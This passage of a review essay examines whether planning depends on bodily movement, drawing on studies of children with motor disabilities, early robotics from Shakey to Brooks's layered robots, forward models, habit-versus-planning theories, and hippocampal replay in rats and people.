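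These studies are small, and finding no difference between groups of about a dozen isn't strong evidence that the groups are equal. The significantly better results are harder to dismiss. The children were also two or three years old when tested, so they may have been late to acquire skills that crawling babies show at nine months, and caught up by then.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving about by oneself is neither necessary nor sufficient for these skills. They suggest that the children learn to get adults to move things for them, and so find out through language what other children find out by exploring. They also suggest that the children pay closer attention, much as Walk's kittens did. In the three-place search, the children with the disease took longer to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, whereas weak muscles would have slowed them on both. Oudgenoeg-Paz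 and Rivière warn that the brain may develop differently in children with such a disease, so what these children can do without crawling doesn't reveal how other children normally develop these skills.

People born without limbs could be a second case, but there is little evidence about them. Mano, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Characteristics in Children With Congenital Unilateral Upper Limb Deficiencies*, gave an intelligence test to ten children aged four to six who had been born with part of one arm missing. They found nothing unusual in the children's cognitive level, but all ten could explore with their other arm. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* examines how eight adults born without arms, one of whom also had no legs, recognise other people's actions, so it doesn't directly show whether they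 can plan.

### Planning with cerebral palsy

Researchers have studied planning in people with cerebral palsy, the most common movement disability of childhood. But the condition usually comes from an injury to the developing brain, which can impair movement and thinking independently. We therefore can't tell from poor results whether the lack of movement did any harm.

Zimonyi, Kói and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Executive Function Skills between Patients with Cerebral Palsy*, combined 15 studies that included 470 people with cerebral palsy. These people scored 0.82 standard deviations below typically developing people, a large gap, on executive functions, the skills people use to control their own thinking, such as holding information in mind and suppressing impulses. Only two of the studies measured planning. In those, people with cerebral palsy scored 0.71 standard deviations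 lower on average, but the confidence interval ran from 3.05 below to 1.62 above, which is too wide to show whether they plan worse or better than typically developing people.

If immobility caused the deficit, people with milder movement problems should have a smaller one. Zimonyi and colleagues couldn't test this properly, because none of their studies looked only at people with severe impairments. But the seven studies made up mostly of milder cases had an average gap of 0.80, almost the same as the overall figure, which points to the brain injury as the cause. However, Anderson and colleagues cite work in which the severity of the movement disability and the severity of the brain damage contributed independently to spatial difficulties.

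Some standard planning tests also require participants to move objects by hand, so a child who can't do this can't take them in their usual form. In the Tower of London, for example, the participant moves three coloured beads from a starting position to a target position in as few moves as possible. According to *Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and behavioural planning deficiencies in South African primary school children*, an early wrong move can make the puzzle almost unsolvable, so the participant has to think ahead.

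Stadskleiv, von Tetzchner and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Investigating executive functions in children with severe speech and movement disorders*. They recruited 29 children aged 6 to 15, nearly all with cerebral palsy, who couldn't speak intelligibly and used communication aids instead. More than half were at the most severe level on the standard scales for both body and hand movement. Each child could see a model, such as a tower of Lego blocks or a string of beads, and had to instruct a partner who couldn't see it to build a copy. The children gave instructions by pointing, looking at symbols, or pressing switches to select letters.

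These children got 64.7% of the models exactly right, compared with 92.6% for 27 speaking children, and took almost five times as long. The 14 who could spell got 88.6% right. On a planning scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means a clear plan from the beginning, they averaged 2.8, the same as the speaking children. The 15 who used only picture symbols got 43.9% right and averaged 2.2 on the planning scale.

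The spellers were, if anything, more physically impaired than the symbol users. Ten of the 14 spellers were at the most severe level for body movement, compared with seven of the 15 symbol users. So the severity of movement impairment doesn't explain who planned well. The spellers' better understanding of language might explain it, as might their age, since they were more than two years older on average. Stadskleiv and colleagues think that finding symbols page by page uses up some of the capacity a child needs for the task itself.

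The researchers looked for children whose teachers did not consider them intellectually impaired, so the results don't show how common good planning is among children with cerebral palsy. The task is also not very demanding, because the model stays in view and the child only has to choose a sensible order of instructions. But if even a few people manage without something, it isn't necessary, and several of these children planned well with almost no control over their limbs.

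### What is left of the developmental claim

It is still possible that a child needs some control over what happens next to learn to plan, since all of these children had some. A child who directs a partner by eye gaze sees the tower go up, notices a wrong block and corrects the instruction, which is a closed loop even though the partner moves the blocks. The children with spinal muscular atrophy could look around, talk and ask for things, and most children with type 2 of the disease learn to sit at the usual age. Testing whether control is necessary would require a child who had never influenced anything, which nobody could ethically arrange.

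Individuals therefore very probably don't need to move their own bodies to develop spatial skills, and the more limited evidence on planning points the same way. A weaker claim, that moving about usually speeds up the growth of spatial skills, fits the evidence well. Anderson and colleagues themselves hold that crawling may not be necessary, and that it matters because it almost guarantees that a baby will have the relevant experiences.

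These findings are compatible with the evolutionary claim, since a child with spinal muscular atrophy inherits a brain from ancestors who moved, hunted and fled for hundreds of millions of years. But the children's success isn't evidence for it, because a brain that evolved to plan for some other reason could also develop with little practice at moving.

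## 1984–2007: robots that acted without plans, and brains that predict movement

The studies of children examined how much movement a planner needs. In the 1980s several roboticists asked instead how much planning a moving body needs, and concluded that it needs very little. LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control* contrasts two views of thought. In the classical view in cognitive science, thought exists mainly to plan and sits between sensing and acting. In the embodied view, thought exists to guide action, and the more radical supporters of this view want to remove the thinking stage altogether. Citing the embodied tradition as support for the idea that acting drives planning therefore means citing many people who thought acting made planning unnecessary.

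### Braitenberg's vehicles

The simplest example comes from *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments by the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg. A cart has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives one of the motors. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the right. If each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, the right wheel turns faster and the cart turns left, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the left wheel turns faster and the cart heads for the lamp, speeding up until it hits it. Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. If the sensors slow the motors instead, a cart with uncrossed wires turns towards the lamp and stops near it.

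Braitenberg argued that people who see only the behaviour imagine a far more complicated mechanism than the one producing it. This applies to animals too. A rat that headed for the lamp in Tolman's sunburst maze would have needed little more than a pair of crossed wires.

These carts can react only to what their sensors detect at that moment. Braitenberg didn't think this was enough for everything, and his later vehicles are more elaborate. The thirteenth predicts what will happen next from what has usually followed in the past, and the fourteenth favours the more pleasant of the possible next states.

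### Shakey

The roboticists were reacting against machines like Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972. Shakey used a television camera to find objects and added them to a central model of the world, a long list of logical statements about things such as which rooms each door connected. A program called STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, and another program carried out the sequence and checked the results.

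*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the design of an experiment in which someone tells Shakey to block a certain door with a certain box. STRIPS finds a route through two doorways to the box. The experimenters then put another box in front of the second doorway. They expected Shakey to measure the new box, record that the doorway was blocked, and reuse the same general plan with a different door. This is planning in the full sense, and the search was general within a world of rooms, doors and boxes.

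Shakey worked only in rooms that the researchers had prepared. They painted the blocks plain red, grey or white so that the camera could find the edges, and fitted dark baseboards to mark where the walls met the floor. Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), claimed that after twenty years no mobile robot working in a more ordinary setting, such as an office, had matched everything Shakey did. Robots that sensed, updated a model, planned and then acted could take one to five minutes or more per round, long enough for a person to walk in and out of the room. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, recalled that on a very good day Shakey made and carried out its plans over a period of hours.

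But some of this slowness came from the computers of the time, and Shakey's software did not follow its plans blindly. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) describe in *Shakey* a middle layer of routines, such as one for going through a door, that kept checking a list of conditions and trying again until they succeeded. They also doubt that Shakey travelled as much as a kilometre in total, so there was little evidence of how well it would have coped with more ordinary surroundings.

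### Brooks's layers

Shakey's designers divided the task into stages, and all of them had to work before the robot could do anything. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead divided it into layers of behaviour. Each layer connects sensing to movement, and the lowest can control the robot without the others.

| Layer | What it adds | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
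| 0 | Treats each object the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and stops it if something is dead ahead | Found an open space and stayed there until someone came near |
| 1 | Picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and bends it away from obstacles | Wandered about a laboratory and a machine room |
| 2 | Looks for a corridor of free space when the robot has been idle for a few seconds, then heads along it | Went to a distant point, with detours round people |

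The layers consist of small modules that send simple messages along fixed wires. In layer 0, a module called Runaway sends commands to the module that turns the robot. In layer 1, a module called Avoid is wired to the same input, and each message it sends replaces Runaway's commands for a fixed time. Runaway keeps working, so its commands get through again if layer 1 fails. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture, because higher layers take over the roles of lower ones. Layer 2 replaces the random headings from layer 1 with its own, but sends them through Avoid, so the robot still steers round obstacles.

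Brooks's robot hit nothing in several hours, although he admits that the people around it moved slowly. When a sonar error made it pick a target behind a wall, it approached until the pull of the target balanced the push of the wall, and stopped. After a few seconds, layer 2 detected that the robot was idle and chose another target. The robot got unstuck by abandoning its goal, whereas a planner with a map could have found the door.

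Brooks's 1986 list of eight levels of competence included maps and route planning at level 3 and plans that change the world at level 6, though he had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. By 1991 he was arguing that complete internal models were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. He said the world is its own best model because a stored model leaves things out and goes out of date, while a robot that senses often enough can look instead of remembering. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground with 57 simple modules and no specified path for its body. Successive layers made it stand, walk without feedback, and adjust to the force on each leg and the tilt of its body.

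The argument is convincing for a robot walking on rough ground, but it fails at the junction from the worked example. An animal there can find out that the tree is empty only by walking to it. Looking again shows the animal its current surroundings, but not the results of an action it hasn't taken.

Brooks later complained that critics had misread him, according to *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with a paper he published in 1991. He accepted partial models of the world but objected to traditional representations and to explicit goals inside the machine. The objection to goals matters more for planning, because general-purpose search needs a goal that can be replaced with another.

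Maja Matarić's Toto, a later robot in the same tradition, built a map as it moved, and Brooks describes it with approval. It gave each landmark it met a small group of modules that recorded the neighbouring landmarks. When Toto had to reach a goal, activity spread from one module group to the next and directed the robot along a route. Toto had no central model, but it could use the same map to reach different places, which is a narrow form of general-purpose search. Other researchers put a conventional planner on top of a reactive system, so that the planner chose the steps and the reactive system handled the details. Hartley and Pipitone tried subsumption and found that higher layers interfered with lower ones so much that a small change at the bottom could require redesigning the whole system.

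Brooks also distinguished situated systems, which respond to the world as it is now, from embodied systems, which have bodies whose actions affect their own sensations. An airline reservation system is situated but has no body. A paint-spraying robot that repeats a fixed series of movements has a body but isn't situated, because it doesn't sense the shape of the object it paints. *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for research on complete agents, and that software environments such as operating systems and databases would also work. These environments have feedback and delayed consequences, and they are much cheaper to experiment with.

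### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that programmers had found it fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at board games, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and moving feel easy because the machinery for them is so good. He thought reasoning was a thin layer that works only because of the older knowledge beneath it.

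Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The rules of chess give a program an exact world model, and the whole board is always visible, whereas most of the difficulty in Shakey's rooms was getting a usable model from a camera. A chess program also reasons quite well without any knowledge of movement, so Moravec's claim that such knowledge supports reasoning can't hold for every kind of reasoning.

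His timescale is awkward for a simple version of the evolutionary claim. If animals acted for hundreds of millions of years before abstract thought appeared, then acting was not enough to produce it. But planning a route requires much less than abstract thought, and may be much older. Engineering at the time also separated acting from planning. In his part of the retrospective on Shakey, Feigenbaum recalls that a Japanese company showed him a humanoid robot in 1993 that could walk reliably and climb stairs, but had no problem-solving or goal-directed behaviour.

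### Late feedback and forward models

Looking again also takes time. When something stretches an arm muscle, the first reflex correction comes after roughly 30 to 50 milliseconds, and a correction that depends on vision takes about 100 to 200. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in 150 milliseconds. A rapid eye movement usually ends before visual feedback could correct it. Strong corrections based on late measurements also make errors grow, as they did in the heating example.

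An animal can get round the delay because it knows what it has just told its muscles to do. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt showed in 1950 that flies use this information. If a striped cylinder turns around a fly, a reflex makes the fly turn with it, which keeps it steady. When the fly turns by itself, the stripes also sweep across its eyes, yet the reflex doesn't pull it back. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt showed that the reflex doesn't simply switch off during the fly's own movements. They twisted the fly's head through 180 degrees and fixed it there, so that it saw every turn reversed. The fly circled continuously, whereas it would have turned normally if the reflex had been off.

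They concluded that the nervous system keeps a copy of the motor command and compares it with the signals from the senses. Suppose a normal fly commands a turn of 10 degrees to the right. Its eyes register a turn of 10 degrees to the right, so the difference is zero and the reflex does nothing. With the head twisted, the eyes register 10 degrees to the left. The fly seems to be 20 degrees short of its target, so the reflex turns it further right, which increases the apparent error.

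Chris Miall and Daniel Wolpert extended this idea in their 1996 review of forward models in human movement. The brain combines its estimate of the body's current state with the copy of the command to predict the next state, then corrects the prediction when sensory feedback arrives. Suppose vision is 150 milliseconds late and the brain commands the hand to move 5 centimetres every 50 milliseconds. The latest image shows the hand at 10 centimetres, but the brain had predicted 12 for that moment. The three commands sent since then add 15 centimetres, so the hand should now be at 27 based on the prediction, or 25 based on the image. If the brain weighted both equally, its estimate would be 26.

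These predictions are precise in time. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people use a robot to stroke their own palms, and the strokes felt more ticklish when the robot delayed them by a few tenths of a second. Presumably the sensation no longer arrived when the brain predicted it would.

### From a tenth of a second to several futures

In *The Emulation Theory of Representation* (2004), Rick Grush proposed that people also use this machinery to imagine. During movement, what he calls an emulator runs alongside the body, and the brain combines its predictions with feedback, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the brain blocks the commands to the muscles and ignores the senses, the same commands still drive the emulator, which produces imitation sensations. A person could try out several movements this way and compare the results. Grush argued that the commands alone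 would not be enough to imagine a movement, because a command to the arm contains no information about how the movement will look or feel.

This is the most direct route from acting to planning in this literature. Craik had proposed that the brain contains a small-scale model, and Grush's account suggests why an animal would have one before it planned anything. Grush's account has some support. Jean Decety and colleagues found that people took about as long to imagine walking to a target as to walk there.

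But a forward model falls far short of a planner, because its errors compound and the number of options grows quickly. Suppose each prediction covers 100 milliseconds and enlarges any existing error by 5%. During movement this hardly matters, because feedback keeps correcting the estimate. Without feedback, the error is 1.6 times as large after one second and about 130 times as large after ten. With three possible movements every 100 milliseconds, there are also 59,049 different sequences for the first second alone. Planning requires larger steps, such as "go to the stream", and a model of muscles and joints doesn't predict what those lead to.

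An animal's forward model also lacks the facts needed to choose a route. It can predict how the animal's legs will feel on the left path, but not whether there is food in the tree. Grush extended his idea to emulators of objects in the surroundings. Delayed feedback does give a hunter a reason to predict where its prey will be in a tenth of a second, but no reason to model a tree on the far side of a hill. The fly compares a copy of its motor commands with sensory feedback, but as far as anyone knows it doesn't compare routes.

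The predictions that guide movement may not be available for deliberate choice. LibreTexts describes a patient with brain damage who could not report the orientation of a slot but could put objects through it normally. In another experiment, people didn't notice that a target had moved while their eyes were moving towards it, but their hands went to the new position.

Engineers have shown that the step is possible for a body model. One simulated six-legged walker uses a model of its own body to coordinate its joints and correct faulty sensor readings. The same model can predict where the legs would end up, and so plan ahead. The designers had to arrange for that second use, though, and good walking does not require it. (Later engineers trained walking controllers by reward instead of designing them by hand.)

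### Actions that compete

Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis (2007) suggests that ordinary choices of action involve less planning than they seem to. An affordance is an action that an animal's surroundings make possible, such as running through a gap. Cisek proposed that the brain uses what the animal sees to prepare several possible movements at once, whereas on the usual account it decides what to do before preparing a movement. In his proposal, the possible movements suppress one another until one wins, and other parts of the brain favour some over others according to reward and other needs. Cisek and John Kalaska had recorded brain activity in monkeys that saw two possible targets for a reach before a colour cue showed which was correct. Cells in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, represented both reaches until the cue came, and then only the correct one.

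Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, give the example of a mouse running towards an obstacle. At first, its possible directions average out to straight ahead. As it gets closer, they separate into left and right, but it can still run straight on. The mouse has to choose only when running straight on no longer works. Working out the whole path in advance would fail if the obstacles moved unpredictably. They argue that distant ancestors of humans faced mainly decisions of this kind. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, describes the nervous system as evolving by extending feedback control further and further into the world.

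Like Brooks's layers, the competing movements run in parallel and need no central model. But Brooks gave his layers a fixed order of priority, while in Cisek's account the winner depends on the situation and on the value of each action, so something has to supply those values.

Cisek and Pastor-Bernier argue that for an animal in flight, judging the geometry is difficult and estimating the value of what is on offer is trivial by comparison. At the junction, estimating value is the harder problem. Both paths are easy to walk, and a brain of the kind Cisek describes could have both turns ready before the animal arrived, but the animal can't see the difference between the paths from there. Either a cached value or a prediction of where each path leads has to decide between the turns, and only the prediction would favour the right path on the first visit after the tree was emptied. On this account,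 planning only has to favour one of the movements that the animal has already prepared, rather than produce the movement itself.

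## Since 2005: when brains plan and when they rely on habit

In the early 1980s psychologists devised a test of whether a rat is acting on cached values or on predictions of what its actions will lead to. In 2005 three theorists proposed a rule for when a brain uses each.

### The devaluation test

In the test that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then remove the lever and repeatedly let the rats eat pellets and inject them with a drug that makes them ill, until the rats refuse the pellets. The rats then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

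The lever must give no pellets during the test, because a rat that tasted them again could learn directly that pressing now leads to bad food. The cached value of pressing starts out as high as it was before the illness. A rat can know to press less only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever gives pellets, and that the pellets are now bad. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less than rats whose illness had not followed the pellets.

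Adams then varied the amount of practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets cut back their pressing after the illness, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked pellets. The extra practice seems to have turned a planned action into a habit. But rats that learn two actions for two different foods can stay sensitive to devaluation after long training, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce habits in people through longer training had all failed.

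### Two controllers

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain runs two controllers in parallel, a habit controller that relies on cached values and a planning controller, and that the one with the less uncertain estimates determines each choice.

The cached controller stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) gives a common version of the update rule, which in its simplest form is

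*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is the action the animal takes there, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better the outcome was than the stored value implied.

The planning controller stores no values for actions. It counts where each action has led, which gives it an estimate *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of the odds, and it records the reward *r*(*s*′) in each situation. When a choice comes up, it calculates

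*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*r*(*s*′) + the best *Q* available at *s*′],

adding up over every situation the action could lead to. To get the best *Q* at *s*′, it applies the same formula one step further ahead. Illness changes *r* for the pellets, so the value of pressing drops the next time the planner calculates it.

The two controllers' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. The cached controller learns slowly, because each update relies on another stored value that may be wrong. The planner learns more from each experience, but every step of its search adds some error, since no brain can follow all the branches exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after *n* tries the cached controller's uncertainty is 1/*n*, and the planner's is 0.2/*n* plus 0.01 for each step it looks ahead. If the food is five steps away, the planner is less uncertain for the first 16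 tries, and then the cached controller takes over. If the food is one step away, the planner stays in control for the first 80 tries.

This helps explain an odd result in rats. After long practice they keep pressing the lever for food that has made them ill, but they make fewer trips to the tray where the food arrives, which is a step closer to eating. The theory also predicts that planning persists when rewards keep changing. If only the last ten tries are recent enough to be useful, the uncertainty of the cached value in the example never falls below 0.1. The planner's uncertainty is 0.07 at five steps, so habit never takes over.

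In this theory the contest is only about accuracy. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues later added the cost of the time that planning takes.

According to *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition*, Daw, Niv and Dayan placed the planner in the prefrontal cortex and the cache in the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, and later work has tied planning to a neighbouring part of the striatum. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) tested the role of the prefrontal cortex in people. Disrupting the right side of the region made their choices more habitual, while disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with a low working memory capacity, which fits the idea that planning uses a limited resource.

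### The two-step task

An experimenter can devalue a food only once or twice per rat. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that poses a similar problem in every round. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. A round began with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and B had the opposite odds. Each screen offered two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted between 25% and 75%, so the players had to keep learning.

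Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, picks a symbol there and wins. A cached controller that credits the win to the first choice raises the value of A, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.7. A planner raises the value of the symbol on the blue screen instead, and then calculates the chance of winning from each first choice:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

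So the planner switches to B, although B wasn't the choice that led to the win. The two controllers agree after a common transition and disagree after a rare one:

| What happened after choosing A | Cached controller | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common screen, win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Common screen, no win | Leans to B | Leans to B |
| Rare screen, win | Repeats A | Leans to B |
| Rare screen, no win | Leans to B | Repeats A |

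People used both planning and caching. They tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, as the cached controller would, but this also depended on the kind of transition, as it would for a planner. In the best-fitting model, the median player gave 39% of the weight to planned values and 61% to cached ones. Players differed a good deal. Ten of the 17 showed a clear sign of planning, and seven of those ten also showed a clear sign of caching.

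Researchers had taken a signal in the lower part of the striatum to be the cached controller's prediction error, which in theory should contain no information about the task's structure. In brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that the signal also reflected values computed by planning, more strongly in people who planned more. They suggested that the planner might help train the cache, so that a person could later repeat a planned choice without planning again.

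Later researchers have raised problems with the task. The 2016 paper on when planning pays off found that planning earned players almost nothing extra in the original version, so not planning may have been sensible. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, a newer version rewards planning more. A planner could also look habitual by choosing whole sequences, such as "A, then the left symbol", and repeating one that had just been rewarded. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) separates habit from this kind of planning experimentally and finds evidence that people do both. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that when they explained the task more thoroughly, people's choices looked almost entirely planned.

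The 39% figure varies between studies. In a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, the average weight on planning was 0.63. It was no lower in severe cases than in mild ones, though many theorists see addiction as habit out of control. Results from the task are good evidence that people use a world model when they choose, but the task is a poor measure of how much of everyday behaviour is habit.

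### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

A planner has to represent places it might go before it goes there. Neuroscientists can look for this in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Many of its cells, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of them at once, researchers can work out which location the activity represents, even when the animal is somewhere else.

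Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded neurons in the CA3 region of the hippocampus while rats ran through mazes with T-shaped choices. As a rat made its decision, the location these neurons represented moved ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. This activity resembles considering each option in turn, and it tends to occur when rats pause and look each way, as Tolman described. Redish (2016), in *Vicarious trial and error*, points out that at other times rats run on as if they had already decided.

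A brain may represent an option without evaluating it, though. Kenneth Kay and colleagues found that rats' place cells switched between representing two upcoming paths about eight times a second, even while the rats were running. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the switching grew stronger as the rats neared the decision point but didn't seem to control which path they took. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021), the represented path reached further ahead of the rats as they learned where the reward was, on both correct and incorrect trials.

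Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found a tighter link to behaviour. Four rats searched a 2-metre by 2-metre arena with 36 wells. Liquid chocolate appeared alternately in an unpredictable well and in a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable wells never repeated, so every trip home started from a new place.

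Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 cells at once and detected 2,028 events in which the location the cells represented swept along a path while the rat stood still. The events lasted 104 milliseconds on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When the rat was away from home, the paths ended at the home well more often than at any other place, and they matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This held even on the first 19 trials. The rats couldn't have been repeating a practised route, because they had never made that trip for that reward.

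But an event that matches the coming route may reflect a decision the rat has already made. The arena also had no walls inside it, so the rats had no obstacles to get around. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O’Keefe, 2022) suggests another way the hippocampus could guide a rat. Place cells in the study preferred particular directions of travel, and these directions converged near the goal. When the researchers moved the goal, the directions shifted towards the new one. A rat could follow them without trying out any route in advance, although something would still have to reset them when the goal moved.

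### Replay for planning and replay for memory

Similar sequences, known as replay, also occur after a run and during sleep, when there is no choice to make. They often go backwards from the reward. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that each step of replay, forward or backward, uses a remembered experience to update a cached value. On their account, planning consists of these updates, which can happen at the moment of choice or long before it.

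*Exploring replay* (2025) describes a theory of which memories a brain should replay. The value of replaying a step is its gain multiplied by its need. Gain is how much more reward the animal would collect per visit if the update changed its choice. Need is how often the animal expects to return to that situation, with earlier visits counting for more. If an animal has just seen its food tree empty and would switch to a stream that yields 2 more units per visit, the gain is 2. With a need of 5, the replay is worth 10. Learning that the tree holds more food than before has a gain of zero if the animal was going there anyway.

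Need is greatest just ahead of the animal, and gain is greatest just behind it when it finds an unexpected reward. So the theory predicts forward replay before a run and backward replay after it. In rat data from 2007, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run and 395 of 464 backward ones came after. The theory also predicts replay of places to avoid. After rats got a shock at one end of a track, their replays ran towards that end, and the rats then stayed away from it.

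Calculating the gain is difficult because the brain would need to know what a replay will teach it before replaying. Mattar and Daw offered their theory as a standard for the best possible replay and didn't claim to know how a brain could find it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) avoids the calculation by choosing memories according to how often the animal has had the experience and how the places connect. In simulations, this produces learning almost as fast as the best possible replay does.

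If a brain can plan during rest, an animal could pass the devaluation test without looking ahead at the lever. It could already have revised the value of pressing while sitting in its cage. People seem to do something similar. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), people whose brains showed more replay during breaks were more likely to change their choices correctly after the rewards had changed.

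Another group of researchers thinks replay mostly preserves memories. They put four rats in a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a reward. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards, the rewarded arm changed without warning. The rats had to wait up to 20 seconds before choosing an arm, which gave them time to plan. While they searched for the new arm, about 20% of the replays of distant places before a choice were of the previously rewarded arm, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Replay of the arm the rat was about to choose was only slightly above chance, and only in two of the rats. Replay of a particular arm didn't help predict whether the rat would go there.

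This is strong evidence against the simple view that replay shows an animal's next move, but weaker evidence against planning in general. These rats knew the maze thoroughly and only had to remember which arm held the reward, while Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to set off for a new goal from unfamiliar starting points. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found both patterns in people. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths increased when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, they were more likely to replay paths they hadn't visited recently. Papale, Zielinski and colleagues found that when rats had more bursts of the brain activity that accompanies replay at the reward site, they tended to pause and look around less at the next choice point, perhaps because they had less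 left to work out.

### What sets off planning

Of the conditions that might lead brains to plan, a changed goal has the most evidence. The devaluation test changes what the animal wants, and the home well moved every day. According to *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026), hippocampal sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off differ depending on where it is about to go. The hippocampus may matter much less when the goal stays in one place. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals took new routes to a fixed goal without it.

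Novelty also encourages planning, but only up to a point. An animal in a completely unfamiliar place has no model to search, so it has to explore first. Rats pause and look most when they know their options but haven't yet settled into a routine. Replay is also more frequent in new surroundings than in familiar ones, as Mattar and Daw's theory predicts, because there is more to gain from it.

Wouter Kool and colleagues found in 2017 that people planned more on trials with five times the usual reward, provided that planning improved their results. But Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf found in 2009 that people under stress kept choosing food they had already eaten their fill of, as they would if acting out of habit. An animal in danger has a lot to gain from planning, but stress may make it less able to plan. Planning also takes time. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal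 replay and human behavior* (2024) focuses on this problem, simulating a network that learns when to stop and imagine a sequence of moves and when to just move.

Delay has the least direct support, since none of these experiments varied it while keeping everything else the same. In the 2005 theory, a longer chain of actions favours planning by slowing the cache's learning, but it also adds error to the planner's search.

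An animal can move around, get feedback and still act out of habit. Wild rodents rely on well-defined paths (Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026, *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*), and a rat on a familiar path has a body, constant feedback and a need for food. In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same side, and then started them from the opposite side. After eight days of training, most rats went to the place where the food had been. After sixteen days, most made the same turn as before, which now took them to the wrong arm. When Packard and McGaugh numbed part of the striatum on day 16, the rats went to the right place again, so they had not forgotten where the food was.

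## Since 2009: which habitats made planning worth its cost

Habit takes little effort and is usually good enough, so the evolutionary claim has to explain when planning helped an animal enough to justify the extra effort. The best-known account of why animals have brains, which starts from movement, explains very little about planning.

### Brains for moving

The neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert argued in a 2011 talk that brains evolved only to produce adaptable and complex movements. His best-known example is the sea squirt, which has a simple nervous system as a swimming larva. The adult attaches itself to a rock for life and digests much of that nervous system.

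MacIver (2009), in *Neuroethology*, also uses the sea squirt larva and adds some physics. Drag dominates the movement of an animal smaller than about a millimetre, so it stops as soon as it stops pushing. A larger animal coasts. To stop at a piece of food, it has to detect the food before touching it and work out when to stop pushing. Larger, faster animals therefore need to predict, but only a moment of their own motion, which a forward model can do without comparing routes.

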